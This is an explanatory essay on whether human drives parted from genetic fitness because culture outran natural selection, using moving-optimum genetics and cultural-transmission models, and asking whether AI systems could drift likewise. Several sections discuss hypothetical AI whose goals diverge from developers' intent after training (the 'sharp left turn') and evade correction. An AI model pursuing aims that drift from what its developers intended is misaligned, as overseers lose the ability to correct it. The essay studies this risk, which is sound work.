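# Did human drives part from fitness because culture outran natural selection, and could AI training have the same gap?

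## The argument and the ideas it needs

Value drift is a widening gap between what agents pursue and what the process that shaped them selected for. Writers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often use humans as an example. Over millions of years, natural selection shaped human appetites around the spread of genes, yet people now use contraception, go on diets and drink cola. One explanation is that learning and culture transformed human life within a few thousand years, too fast for selection to have caught up. If that is right, something similar could happen to an AI system that keeps learning, or keeps changing its surroundings, after its training has ended.

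### Selection, drives and the taste for sugar

In natural selection, inherited variants become more common because their carriers leave more descendants. Biologists measure success in it by inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an individual's genes spread, counting its own offspring and its effect on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Relatedness counts only genes that differ within a breeding population. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, notes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that a chimpanzee shares about 95% of a person's genes, but a sister counts as one-half related because she has a 50% chance of sharing any given variant. A gene for helping relatives will spread when r × b > c, where r is the relatedness, b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains and c is the number the helper gives up. For example, a gene that leads someone to have one fewer child in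 order to help a sister raise three more will spread, because half of three is more than one.

Animals do not calculate any of this. They have drives, which are inherited sources of reward or aversion such as hunger or lust, and they work out how to act on them. Evolution gave people hunger, for example, but a hungry person has to figure out that there is cheese in the fridge. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* contrasts drives with the fixed routines of simpler creatures, which grow towards light or court anything with the right red dot on its back.

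Sweet food activates a receptor on the tongue, which sets off a reward in the brain. For a forager, sweetness mostly meant ripe fruit, a source of scarce calories. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky traces how eating sugar led to having offspring: sugar eaten in autumn turns to fat, the fat carries the eater through winter, and the eater mates in spring and has young in summer. No early brain could have planned that far ahead. Instead, the genes that spread produced an immediate reward (the apple tastes good) that tended to go along with having descendants much later.

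Culture is knowledge, skills, norms and aims that individuals pass to one another by learning. Through it people acquired orchards, then refineries, ice cream and sweetened drinks, which trigger the old reward at any hour of any season. The receptor has changed little. Biologists call this an evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that served fitness in past environments no longer does. When slow selection is the cause, the gap between a population's traits and those that would now serve fitness best is its adaptive lag. LessWrong's *Adaptation Executors* gives a good test of whether taste tracks fitness directly. If it did, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. They don't, which *Adaptation Executors* attributes to evolution being too slow to adapt taste to so recent a change.

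The example makes the sweet tooth's effect on fitness sound clearer than it is. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky traces a path from chocolate to weight gain to fewer dates to fewer children, but he offers no measurements for any of the steps. Harm to health doesn't always reduce fitness, since diabetes that develops at sixty can shorten a person's life without changing how many children they have.

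### Training and deployment

An outer process also shapes the behaviour of current AI systems. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers run the network on examples, compute a loss that measures how far its output falls short, and find which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss. They then move each weight a small step in that direction by subtracting a step size times the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. This method is called gradient descent, and training repeats it many times. Deployment is the release of the trained system for use. Developers usually keep the weights fixed after that, but stored memory, new tools, code the system writes, or further weight updates can still cause lasting changes in its behaviour. Any such change is learning in use. A system can also go wrong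 without learning anything, because the situations it meets differ from those in which it was shaped. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. The sweetened drink is an example, because natural selection shaped the human tongue on fruit.

### The argument from speed

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Selection installed drives that only stood in for fitness, such as a taste for sweet food, and installed no drive for fitness itself.
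2. Culture changed the human environment much faster than selection could revise those drives.
3. So human behaviour left the path that would maximise fitness.

The conclusion depends on more premises than it first seems to. One is that human behaviour served fitness before culture outran natural selection. This premise needs careful wording, because fitness is relative and a whole species cannot raise its average. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes supposes that each ancient human was roughly at a local maximum of their own fitness, given what everyone else was doing. That is a reasonable reading of the premise, but it is still an assumption.

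The direction of cultural change matters as well as its speed. People learned to sew warm clothes and to dry fruit for the winter, and these changes presumably helped them survive and reproduce, even though they were also fast compared with natural selection. A difference in speed can explain why a mismatch between drives and surroundings lasts, but not why it arose.

How far people have strayed is also open to dispute. Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, holds that humans mostly still carry out the old behaviours, in somewhat different forms and proportions. On that view, a person drinking cola is doing much the same thing as an ancestor eating fruit. Sotala and the argument's defenders can agree about this example and still disagree, because he is asking whether the drive still operates and they are asking whether it still increases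 the number of descendants.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim

The best-known users of the human example are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their main point is that fitness was never represented in the human mind, not that culture changed faster than selection could. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, Yudkowsky argues that training a system very hard on an exact loss does not give it an internal representation of that loss to keep pursuing in new surroundings. Humans are his one observed case. Selection favoured fitness throughout, but humans ended up with a great many desires, none of them for fitness.

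Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), gives the same account in chronological order. Apes that could not reason about fitness ate from hunger and mated for pleasure. Their descendants can reason about it, but they still eat for the taste and would fight anyone who tried to replace that enjoyment with a calculation. Soares expects AI to reach a comparable point, which he calls the sharp left turn, where the system's abilities extend to new domains but its alignment (its pursuit of what its developers intended) does not. Quintin Pope rejects the inference from humans to AI in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

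Abilities carry over to new domains more readily than aims because experience corrects false beliefs in almost any surroundings. A forager who is wrong about where fruit grows goes hungry. Liking sweetness for its own sake, however, involves no mistake about the world, so experience has nothing to correct. Soares pictures many different tasks pushing a mind towards the same accurate ways of thinking, while leaving its final aim free to vary. Natural selection does eventually penalise a taste that reduces the number of descendants, but only over generations, so the speed of cultural change still matters.

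Two changes to the sugar example separate the argument from speed from the claim about stand-in goals. First, if the drinker aimed at fitness itself, they would stop on learning that sweetened drinks were reducing their number of descendants, however fast culture changed. Yudkowsky says much the same in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where an organism that valued reproduction itself would give up fatty food on learning that it no longer helped. Second, if the drinker had an ordinary sweet tooth but selection worked as fast as culture, the taste would weaken as sweetened drinks became harmful to fitness. Behaviour would stay close to what maximises fitness, even though nobody had fitness in mind. So the argument from speed depends on the claim about stand-in goals, but that claim could be true even if culture changed slowly.

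Speed does matter in Yudkowsky's account, though. Elsewhere in the list, MIRI dates the human break with fitness late. Farming, which began some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, did not cause it immediately. Contraception and other new technology then came "in one very fast burst" relative to selection, while cultural evolution was reshaping how people thought, and many of the conditions that had kept behaviour near fitness failed together. *Thou Art Godshatter* uses the slowness of selection to explain something else, why selection never rebuilt the ape brain around fitness. It did not do so because adding foresight to existing rewards was a far smaller change than starting again. Yudkowsky allows that another billion years of selection might have completed the rebuilding.

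### Two kinds of value drift

In one kind of drift, the drives stay the same and the options change. Cola is one example. Byrnes adds video games, which appeal to an inherited taste for exploring, and observes that such inventions tend to trigger a drive more strongly and directly than whatever came before them. This is to be expected, because a company that can sell more drinks by adding sugar will add it, so the options shift toward what people already crave.

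The exact product is harder to foresee. Yudkowsky has argued that aliens who knew all about the human taste for sugar, fat and salt would still fail to predict ice cream, because bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits the description better. Liu (2025) tried this mixture and, in *I Ate Bear Fat to Prove a Point*, reports that it was surprisingly good. One tasting is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that many foods could satisfy the same drive and that the history of cooking and trade determines which of them become common in shops.

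The other kind of drift is a change in the aims themselves. A learned value is one that a person or an AI system acquires through experience or teaching, rather than inheriting it directly. Byrnes mentions people who care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky or exactly which tattoos they have, and people who dislike an inherited drive enough to alter it, for example by taking Ozempic to curb their hunger. *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a weightier example. The Christian belief that God made all human beings, and made them equal in his eyes, helped end most slavery. That belief may have spread partly because it moved Christians to send out missionaries. If so, a person's values depend partly on which ideas spread well, and an idea can spread well whether or not it helps its holders leave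 descendants.

Learned values need not lead away from fitness. Someone who gives up sugar on a doctor's advice still has a sweet tooth, but a new aim overrides it and may well bring them closer to maximum fitness than the drive would. The distinction between new options and changed values also applies to AI models. A model that receives a powerful new tool while its weights and memory stay the same has new options but the same tendencies. If accumulated memories or further training give the model different aims, its values have changed, and a developer who checked only its tools would miss the change.

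### Four conditions for a harmful gap

Both kinds of drift involve a fast process that changes the agent's situation or aims, and a slower correcting process that shapes the agent and could bring it back to target. For humans these are culture and natural selection; for AI they are learning during use and training by developers. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems this way. Death, bankruptcy and reproductive failure correct slowly and wastefully, but they depend on real success and failure, so they limit how far a faster and possibly misguided learner can stray. A firm, for example, can plan badly for years before it goes bankrupt. Differences in speed are therefore common, and they do lasting harm to the original target only if four conditions hold.

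1. The fast process changes the agent's situations or aims.
2. Its results persist.
3. The correcting process cannot respond in time.
4. Nothing inside the fast process holds it to the original target.

Even all four together do not guarantee harm, since a culture may by luck move in a direction that suits the genes.

Byrnes tells a story in which all of these conditions hold. A designer called Ev builds human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high fitness. She gives them a capacity to learn and a set of sensible drives, including the sweet tooth, tests them in Africa at the time, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds that humans have changed their own surroundings and now have ice cream and virtual friends. Her other creatures had sometimes surprised her too, usually because the climate had cooled or a new species had arrived. Those were also mismatches, but they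 did not meet the first condition because the animals' own learning had not caused them.

Byrnes attributes human progress to people generating ideas, selecting the ones that work, and building on them. A forager who learns to boil sap into syrup but tells nobody changes only one life. Once others copy the recipe and improve on it, their grandchildren have a different food supply but the same innate sense of taste.

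The third condition compares two speeds, so neither is enough on its own. If Ev had checked on humans every ten years, she could have weakened their taste for sugar when the first refinery opened. Byrnes accepts that people might supervise AI systems far more closely than Ev supervised humans, and that this would make a considerable difference. For selection, however, an unchanged drive is evidence of lag only if changing it would have increased fitness. If most of the damage from sugar comes after people have had their children, the taste might remain much the same after a thousand generations, and slow selection would not be the reason.

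On the fourth condition, Ev could not make fitness an explicit goal. Byrnes remarks that if people had such a goal, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. Something weaker than an explicit goal might also work. For example, if sweets lowered fertility in some place, a custom that kept them from people of childbearing age would keep behaviour near the target, even if nobody there had heard of genes.

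## Models of selection following a moving target

Whether culture outran natural selection depends partly on how fast selection can follow a change. To work that out, biologists have a standard model from quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary by degree, such as height. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande published the model in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch developed it further in 1995, to find out when a changing environment drives a species to extinction. Biologists now often apply it to species facing a warming climate, but the mathematics isn't specific to climate and works equally well for a human trait in surroundings that culture keeps changing.

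### How far a trait moves in one generation

Take the strength of people's liking for sweet food, and suppose someone could score it on a scale where the standard deviation is one, so that about two-thirds of people fall within one unit of the average. Call the population's average z, and call the strength that would leave the most descendants in present surroundings θ, the optimum. The model needs three more quantities:

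- P is the variance of the trait (the standard deviation squared, so here it is 1).
- G is the additive genetic variance, the part of P due to genes whose effects simply add together. Children predictably inherit this part.
- ω² measures how forgiving selection is. A person at distance d from the optimum has a fitness of exp(−d²/2ω²), compared with 1 for a person exactly on it.

Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, explain how these produce a rate of change. People far from the optimum survive less often, so the survivors' average lies nearer to θ than the old average did. If the trait and the fitness curve are both bell-shaped, the shift is a fraction P/(ω² + P) of the gap between θ and z. Children inherit only a share G/P of that shift, because the rest of their parents' advantage came from upbringing or chance. Multiplying the two fractions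 cancels P, which leaves:

change in z per generation = G(θ − z)/(ω² + P)

Suppose P = 1, G = 0.4 and ω² + P = 20. A person one standard deviation from the optimum then loses a little under 3% of their fitness, and a person two standard deviations away loses about 10%. The survivors' average moves 5% of the way to the optimum. Their children inherit 40% of that shift, so the gap shrinks by 2% in a generation.

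### The lag behind a steadily moving optimum

Now let the optimum move by k standard deviations every generation. The gap grows by k each time and shrinks by 2% of its current size. While the gap is small, it grows more than it shrinks. As it widens, selection pulls harder, until the two balance and the average follows the optimum at a constant distance:

lag = k(ω² + P)/G

*Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* gives Lynch and Lande's own formula for the lag as k times V_S/G, where V_S is ω² + P − G. The two formulas differ by exactly k, the distance the target moves in one generation, so in the example one gives 49k and the other 50k.

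The lag has a cost. Compared with a population whose average sits on the optimum, mean fitness falls to exp(−lag²/2(ω² + P)). The example gives these figures:

| Movement of the optimum per generation (standard deviations) | Lag once it settles (standard deviations) | Mean fitness lost to the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 0.03 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 92% |
| 1 | 50 | practically all |

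The loss of fitness rises steeply with k, the speed of the optimum, because the exponent contains k squared. If the optimum moves ten times as fast, the lag is ten times as long, but the exponent is a hundred times as large.

Whether a population can withstand the loss depends on how many children each couple has. Suppose each couple has four, and only this trait affects their survival. At k = 0.1, slightly more than two of the four survive, so the population just maintains its size. At k = 0.2, only one child survives for every three couples. Such a population could withstand a target moving at most about 0.10 standard deviations per generation. With eight children per couple, that limit would rise only to about 0.15.

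The example's limit is close to a common rule of thumb. Bürger and Krall conclude that even a large population may not survive for long if the optimum moves by about 10% of a standard deviation or more per generation. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) reviewed the later models in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* and thought the figure was probably right, but warned that strong selection or high heritability can raise it. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) put the sustainable rate lower, at 2–4% of a standard deviation or less, in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*. They simulated about 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, using values typical of wild species, and only 5% survived 240,000 generations of steady change. The test is demanding, since 240,000 human generations would take about six million years. A species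 of billions facing a few hundred generations of change could probably tolerate a faster rate.

Kopp and Matuszewski explain that, counterintuitively, when the optimum keeps moving, weaker selection lets a population fall further behind the optimum before the pull towards it becomes strong enough for the population to keep pace. In the example, making selection stricter, so that ω² + P is 10 instead of 20, cuts the lag at k = 0.1 from five standard deviations to two and a half. The loss of fitness falls from 46% to 27%.

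### After a single jump

Some changes happen once and last, as when a refinery opens and sugar becomes permanently cheap. The optimum jumps, and the population then closes 2% of the remaining gap each generation. Half the gap closes in about 34 generations, or roughly 850 years at 25 years per generation.

In the roughly eight generations since industrialisation, 15% of the gap would have closed. If the optimum jumped by three standard deviations, the average would still be more than two and a half standard deviations from it, and the loss of fitness would have fallen only from 20% to 15%. On these numbers, a sweet tooth that had become harmful in 1800 would be nearly as strong today. The argument from speed depends on this result, which follows from the model without unusual assumptions.

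### Why growing human numbers are a puzzle

The same model is a problem for the argument if culture has moved many optima quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the optimum for some important trait has moved one standard deviation per generation since industrialisation. After eight generations, the optimum has moved eight standard deviations, but the population's average has moved only about half of one. By the sixth generation, fewer than two of each couple's four children survive. By the eighth, about one does, and the population is halving every generation.

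A target that moves more slowly has the same effect if it keeps moving long enough. At 0.2 standard deviations per generation, the population starts to shrink after about 36 generations, or 900 years, and people have been farming for roughly ten times as long. Fitness falls further when several traits lag, because the losses multiply if the traits affect survival independently. Two traits that each lag by five standard deviations reduce mean fitness to 29% of its maximum.

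The human population has instead grown from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion, so some part of the simple model must be wrong for humans.

More genetic variation would help, but not enough. Kopp and Matuszewski report that a moving optimum can raise G up to fourfold in large populations, as rare gene variants become common. If G rose from 0.4 to 1.6 in the example, an optimum moving one standard deviation per generation would settle 13 standard deviations ahead of the average, and only one child in 66 would survive. Cultural change has also probably sped up over time, and Greenspoon and Spencer (2021), in *Avoiding extinction under nonlinear environmental change*, found that accelerating change is more dangerous than steady change at the same average rate, unless genetic variation is plentiful or individuals can adjust within their lifetimes or pass adjustments to their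 young.

Weak selection is a better explanation for some traits. Over many generations it allows a large and harmful lag, but over eight generations the lag has little time to build up, and each unit of it does less harm. A population can grow even if its members are far from the optimum in a trait that hardly affects survival. The lag is also small if the optimum moves slowly. At 0.1 standard deviations per generation, it reaches only 0.75 standard deviations after eight generations and reduces fitness by 1.4%. Population growth does rule out a large, uncorrected lag in traits that strongly affect survival. In those traits, either people's behaviour followed the optimum without needing genetic change, or the optimum did not move far.

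### Learning as a substitute for genetic change

An individual can change during its own life, for example by growing thicker fur in a cold year or changing its behaviour. Biologists call this phenotypic plasticity. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010) adds it to the moving-optimum model using two slopes. The first, B, is how far the optimum moves when the environment changes by one unit, such as one degree of warming. The second, b, is how far each individual's trait moves in response to the same change. Genetic change has to make up only the difference between the two.

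In the worked example, the population collapsed when the optimum moved by one standard deviation per generation. If individuals adjust by 90% of that movement, the effective speed falls to 0.1 standard deviations per generation, and a population with four children per couple just survives. If they adjust by 99%, the effective speed is 0.01 and the lag is half a standard deviation. So at this speed, the population survives only if learning covers at least 90% of the change.

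The most plausible reading of human population growth is that learning tracked fitness fairly closely in many traits that affect survival. People who moved to cold places learned to make warm clothes, and people who moved to dry ones learned to store water. The speed of culture therefore doesn't by itself show that culture separated human drives from fitness, because with a slower culture, people would have relied more on genetic change to adapt.

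Plasticity also slows genetic change. When everyone wears a coat, the person who inherits better resistance to cold gains little from it. Chevin and colleagues find that adjustment more than makes up for this weakening of selection, as long as plasticity carries only a small fitness penalty. If the penalty is large enough, an intermediate amount of plasticity lets a population withstand the fastest environmental change. In humans, genes can therefore stay far from what would suit a person without culture in the same place, while behaviour stays close to what serves fitness.

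This adjustment depends on a reliable signal. Kopp and Matuszewski describe great tits in the Netherlands that time their egg-laying by spring temperature, so that their chicks hatch when caterpillars are most abundant. This works as long as temperature predicts when that will be. Models of global warming suggest that the birds' response to temperature will no longer match the best laying date, so their laying dates will drift away from it. Responding strongly to an unreliable signal can make extinction more likely than not responding at all.

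Sweetness is such a signal. Someone who learns where to find the sweetest food is adjusting quickly and skilfully to a new environment, but if sweetness no longer matches what the body needs, better learning takes them further from the optimum. In Chevin and colleagues' terms, b then has the opposite sign to B. If people shift half a unit away from the optimum for every unit it moves, the gap opens one and a half times as fast as if they learned nothing. The model's prediction about fast learning therefore depends on whether the drives that guide it still point towards fitness.

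### Changing the surroundings instead

People also change the world so that their existing traits keep working. When organisms alter their surroundings, and so alter the selection acting on them, biologists call it niche construction. Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, use this idea to dispute the view that modern humans have an unusually large adaptive lag. The evolutionary psychologists they argue against hold that people today have minds adapted to hunting and gathering in Africa.

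Earthworms still have bodies suited to the water their ancestors lived in. They survive on land without having evolved a land animal's body because their tunnelling and casting change the soil so that they can draw in large amounts of water. Laland and Brown see fires, clothes and air conditioning in the same way. These keep the temperature on a person's skin much steadier than the weather outside, so there is little selection for new bodies. In the moving-optimum model, this amounts to holding θ still.

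People sometimes build environments they are badly suited to. Dense towns did this for a time by spreading measles, smallpox and typhoid, but many later built drains and purified their water. Laland and Brown argue that a cultural remedy usually arrives sooner than a genetic one and often makes the genetic one unnecessary. Where no cultural remedy arrives, genes can still respond. Kwa-speaking farmers in West Africa cut clearings in the forest to grow yams, and mosquitoes bred in the standing water that collected there. As malaria spread, so did the sickle-cell variant, one copy of which protects against the disease. Neighbouring Kwa-speakers who farmed differently show no such rise in the variant.

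Laland and Brown cite a review of 62 species in which selection of typical strength would move a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations. That is fast for evolution, but at that rate a trait would have moved only about a third of a standard deviation since industrialisation. The genetic part of their case therefore fits farming much better than it fits sweetened drinks.

Some of the dispute comes from different uses of "lag". Laland and Brown mean a mismatch between behaviour and current selection, so they count a short-sighted person with glasses as well adapted. Their opponents focus on inherited mechanisms, and that person's eyes still see distant things poorly. Both descriptions are correct, but the argument that culture outran natural selection has to hold for behaviour, because its conclusion is that people no longer act in ways that maximise their fitness.

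### Comfort, numbers and fitness

The main weakness in Laland and Brown's argument is that an environment can suit people's drives without serving their fitness. A cup fits the hand and cola suits the tongue, but only the cup is clearly good for the user. Laland and Brown partly accept this point. They count the taste for salt, fat and sugar as a real adaptive lag, because people eat these foods in amounts that sometimes cause disease, and they suggest that diet pills, genetic engineering or more tolerant genes may eventually end the lag. But they regard such cases as exceptions.

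It isn't clear that they are exceptions. A beaver that builds a poor dam leaves fewer young, so selection keeps dam-building close to what serves a beaver's fitness. A company that makes a poor drink loses sales, so its products improve at giving customers what they want. Where what customers want no longer serves fitness, better products can widen the gap. The benefits that Laland and Brown list for logging have the same problem. The companies get rich and many people enjoy the security and comfort of wooden homes, but neither benefit measures how many descendants people leave.

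Their strongest evidence is population growth. They argue that if modern behaviour were mostly bad for fitness, the human population should shrink, yet people began to thrive after they left the conditions they evolved in. This is a serious objection to the view that modern life as a whole is bad for survival and reproduction, but a much weaker one to the claim that people have lower fitness than they could.

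Kopp and Matuszewski also stress that a population's growth depends on absolute fitness, the average number of surviving offspring, while genetic change depends on relative fitness, how individuals do compared with one another. Suppose medicine saves many children who would otherwise have died, and each couple then chooses to have three children when it could raise six. The population grows, but a couple that wanted all six would leave twice as many descendants. In the moving-optimum model, a population can also grow while lagging behind the optimum. If general improvements double the number of children per couple who would survive in a perfectly adapted population, from four to eight, the lag at which the population starts to shrink rises from 5.2 to 7.4 standard deviations.

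Laland and Brown recognise the distinction, but reply that comparing growth rates gives an estimate of relative fitness. They argue that because populations of farmers and city-dwellers have grown faster than those of hunter-gatherers, modern practices can't have lowered fitness compared with ancient ones. That is a fair comparison between ways of life, but it doesn't show that people in a modern city do what would leave them the most descendants there, which is what matters for the argument from speed. Contraception is the obvious example of how they may not. Laland and Brown call the supposed split between adaptive behaviour and reproductive success "an unproven assumption, not an established fact", with some notable exceptions. Only data on how many children different people have can settle whether the split exists.

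Their case narrows the argument from speed. Culture has kept people warm, fed and alive in places where their bodies alone would have failed, which rules out a general collapse of fitness. Lasting harm to fitness is more likely in particular traits, where a drive guides what people learn and build but following it no longer leads to more descendants.

### Goals that selection cannot reach

All of these calculations assume that G is greater than zero. G is the denominator in the lag formula, so the lag grows without limit as G approaches zero. If G is exactly zero, the average never moves, so selection doesn't close the gap in eight generations or in a million, whether the optimum moved quickly, slowly or only once.

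This can happen even when each trait varies on its own. Suppose the genes that weaken the taste for sugar also weaken appetite for food in general, which is harmful. There can then be plenty of genetic variation in each trait, but little or none that would produce the combination selection would favour, a weak sweet tooth with a healthy appetite. Kopp and Matuszewski describe evolution towards such combinations as severely constrained. Bürger and Krall found in simulations that populations died out sooner when the genes for a changing trait also affected a second trait that needed to stay the same.

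Fitness as an explicit goal is a more extreme case. A mutation that alters a receptor could plausibly make a sweet tooth slightly stronger or weaker. But it is hard to say what a slightly stronger aim at inclusive genetic fitness would be in an animal with no idea of genes, or which mutation would produce it. If no mutation could, G for that goal is zero, and we can't infer from the goal's absence in the human mind how fast culture moved. Yudkowsky's suggestion that another billion years of selection might have rebuilt the brain around fitness assumes that useful variation would have arisen in that time. The moving-optimum model can't test that assumption, because G is an input to the model.

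## Models in which culture spreads aims that lower fitness

In the moving-optimum model, culture changes people's surroundings while their inherited drives lag behind. People also learn their aims from one another, and an aim can spread because many people copy it, even if those who hold it have fewer children. In that case, who copies whom matters more than how fast culture changes. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed this idea in the 1980s. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, notes that the field's founding texts used small families as a standard example of culture leading people away from what would maximise their genetic fitness.

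### How an aim passes from one person to another

People inherit genes only from their parents, but they learn from their parents (vertical transmission), from other adults of an older generation, such as teachers (oblique transmission), and from people of about their own age (horizontal transmission). A girl may get her first idea of a good family size from her mother, but by the time she is old enough to act on it, she has met teachers, classmates and colleagues with other ideas.

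If children learned their aims only from their parents, an aim that led people to have fewer children would become rarer every generation, as a gene with the same effect would. But a teacher can pass an aim on to hundreds of pupils without having any children.

Boyd and Richerson explain small families through prestige bias, the tendency to copy people who are successful or respected. It is hard to tell which of a successful person's habits caused the success, so people tend to copy that person's habits in general. Most people can become parents, but few can reach a respected position such as chief executive. Competing for one takes years of study and work, so people who put off having children are more likely to get it. They are then more visible than the average parent, and more people copy them. Some of those who copy their ambition also end up having children late, and having fewer of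 them.

In a passage that Collins quotes in *Maladaptive ideas*, Boyd and Richerson say that beliefs which help someone become an educated professional can spread "even if they limit reproductive success". In their account, this can happen without anyone wanting or recommending a small family. They also think the process can escalate. *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, a post on economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes their comparison with the peacock's tail, which may have grown so large because peahens kept preferring males with the most impressive tails.

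### A trait that costs a fifth of its holders' children

A simple model gives the rate of copying needed for an aim that lowers fitness to spread. Suppose people who put their careers first raise, on average, 80% as many children as other people, and all children start with their parents' aim. Before having children, each young adult without the career aim gets to know one randomly chosen person of the same age. If that person has the aim, the young adult adopts it with probability c, the conversion rate.

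While the aim is rare, nearly everyone its holders get to know is a possible convert. Their four children have to win one convert to match the other families' five, so the conversion rate has to be one in four. In symbols, if q is the small share of people who hold the aim, the share in the next generation is about:

0.8 × (1 + c) × q

This is larger than q when c is above 25%. Once nearly everyone holds the aim, a conversion rate of just over 20% is enough to sustain it. The remaining families still raise five children for every four raised by those with the career aim, but almost all five get to know someone who has it, and if one of them converts, the advantage is gone. Between 20% and 25%, the outcome depends on how many people hold the aim at the start. At 22%, the aim dies out if it starts small, but it takes over if more than 60% of people already hold it.

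Prestige lowers the threshold. If young adults are five times as likely to model themselves on someone with the career aim as on someone without it, each person with the aim gets five times as many chances to convert someone.

| How likely learners are to choose a holder of the aim as their model | Conversion rate needed to spread from rarity | Generations to grow from 1% to half the population, at a conversion rate of 50% |
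|---|---|---|
| As likely as anyone else | 25% | 23 |
| Twice as likely | 12.5% | 10 |
| Five times as likely | 5% | 5 |

Culture in this model is no faster than genes, since each generation has one round of births and one round of copying. The aim still spreads, taking 575 or 125 years depending on whom people look up to. So a slower culture would not have protected fitness from this kind of drift, although the argument from speed implies that it would.

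Colleran describes a model by Ihara and Feldman in which parents have a slight bias towards passing on a taste for education. As schooling increases, people learn more from teachers, and a preference for small families spreads faster than it could through parents alone. Kendal and colleagues added pressure to conform by having a large family. In their model, the small-family preference could spread even against strong natural selection, as long as people learned a lot from their peers and the pressure to conform was weak.

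Culture may spread aims that lower fitness even without prestige. Newson and colleagues suppose that relatives are slightly more likely than unrelated people to encourage one another to have children. In a village full of relatives, this difference and natural selection can together keep families large. When people move away for school or work, relatives become a smaller part of their social circle, and the norm of having many children can weaken over time.

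All these models explain how low fertility spreads better than how it begins. Colleran points out that they typically assume high-status people already have fewer children, without explaining why those people started. Boyd and Richerson's competition for scarce positions is one answer. Another is that people with more education and better jobs give up more when they spend time on children. If so, copying may speed up a change that economic conditions started.

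### Why selection favours copying anyway

Refusing to copy others is dangerous, so natural selection may not have made people less willing to copy, even if copying can spread harmful aims. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe an example in *The cultural evolution of technology*. In the 1840s, a British expedition under Sir John Franklin was trapped in the Arctic ice. The men spent two winters there, one of them on King William Island, and all died of starvation and scurvy. Inuit have lived around the same island for at least 700 years. They survived because they had learned from earlier generations how to make caribou-skin clothes and ambush seals at their breathing holes, not because they were cleverer than Franklin's crew.

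Copying works even when the learner doesn't understand what they are copying. In another example from Boyd and colleagues, a man sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own, and that it is thicker, less tapered and tied with a different plait of sinew. He copies all three features, although only the plait makes a difference. The other two do little harm, and he gets a better bow. Someone who copies a successful lawyer's whole way of life in the same way may also put off having children until 38, which can lower their fitness.

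For most of human history, status and wealth tended to go with reproductive success, so copying prestigious people would usually have served fitness. The inclination to copy them is then a proxy for fitness, much like the taste for sugar. To that extent, the cultural account also involves an adaptive lag, in how people choose whom to copy.

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that culture need not serve fitness on the whole, even though selection can change or remove the capacity for it. Some biologists and anthropologists have argued that selection would have done so if culture didn't serve fitness. Rogers imagined a species whose environment switches between two states, each with its own best behaviour. Some individuals find out the current state for themselves and always behave correctly, but the learning itself lowers their fitness. The others avoid this loss by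 copying a random member of the previous generation.

When copiers are rare, they do very well, because the individuals they copy have almost certainly checked the environment recently. As copiers become more common, they increasingly copy each other, and their information gets older. Copying therefore spreads only until copiers do no better than individuals who check the environment themselves. The fitness of those individuals doesn't depend on what others do, so average fitness ends up exactly where it was before anyone copied.

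For example, suppose finding out which state the environment is in lowers fitness by half as much as knowing it raises fitness, and in each generation there is a 10% chance that the environment is reset to one of its two states at random. Rogers's equations then give a population in which 89% are copiers. Only 78% of the population behaves correctly, whereas everyone did before copying evolved. The fitness the population gains because fewer individuals find out for themselves exactly offsets the fitness it loses through mistakes.

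Rogers's result doesn't explain small families, because the copiers in his model are merely out of date and haven't acquired an aim that reduces their number of children. But it does remove a reason for thinking that small families couldn't have a cultural cause. The model also isn't a description of people, since it leaves out copying the successful and the gradual improvement of what people copy. Rogers presented the adaptiveness of human culture as something still to be explained. Boyd and colleagues report that in later models culture can raise average fitness when learners are related, when people copy only if finding out for themselves is difficult, or when improvements build up over generations. A capacity for culture can therefore raise fitness overall even if some of the aims people acquire through it lower fitness.

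### Culture as the main source of adaptation

Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, argue that culture is taking over from genes as the main way humans adapt. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* describes their 2025 *BioScience* paper, which makes the same case. Some of their reasoning appears in an earlier preprint, *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*. They divide the change in a trait per generation, which depends on heritability and selection as in the moving-optimum model, by the length of a generation. That length is two or three decades for genes, but for culture it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which may be a few seconds. Learners can also choose whom to copy, which makes selection stronger.

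Waring and Wood propose to measure the takeover with an index, which is the variation in a trait that culture explains divided by the variation that culture and genes explain together. If culture explained 30% of the differences between people and genes explained 20%, the index would be 0.6. Their theory predicts that the index rises over time. To test this, researchers would have to separate the effects of culture and genes at several points in history, which is difficult because parents pass on both.

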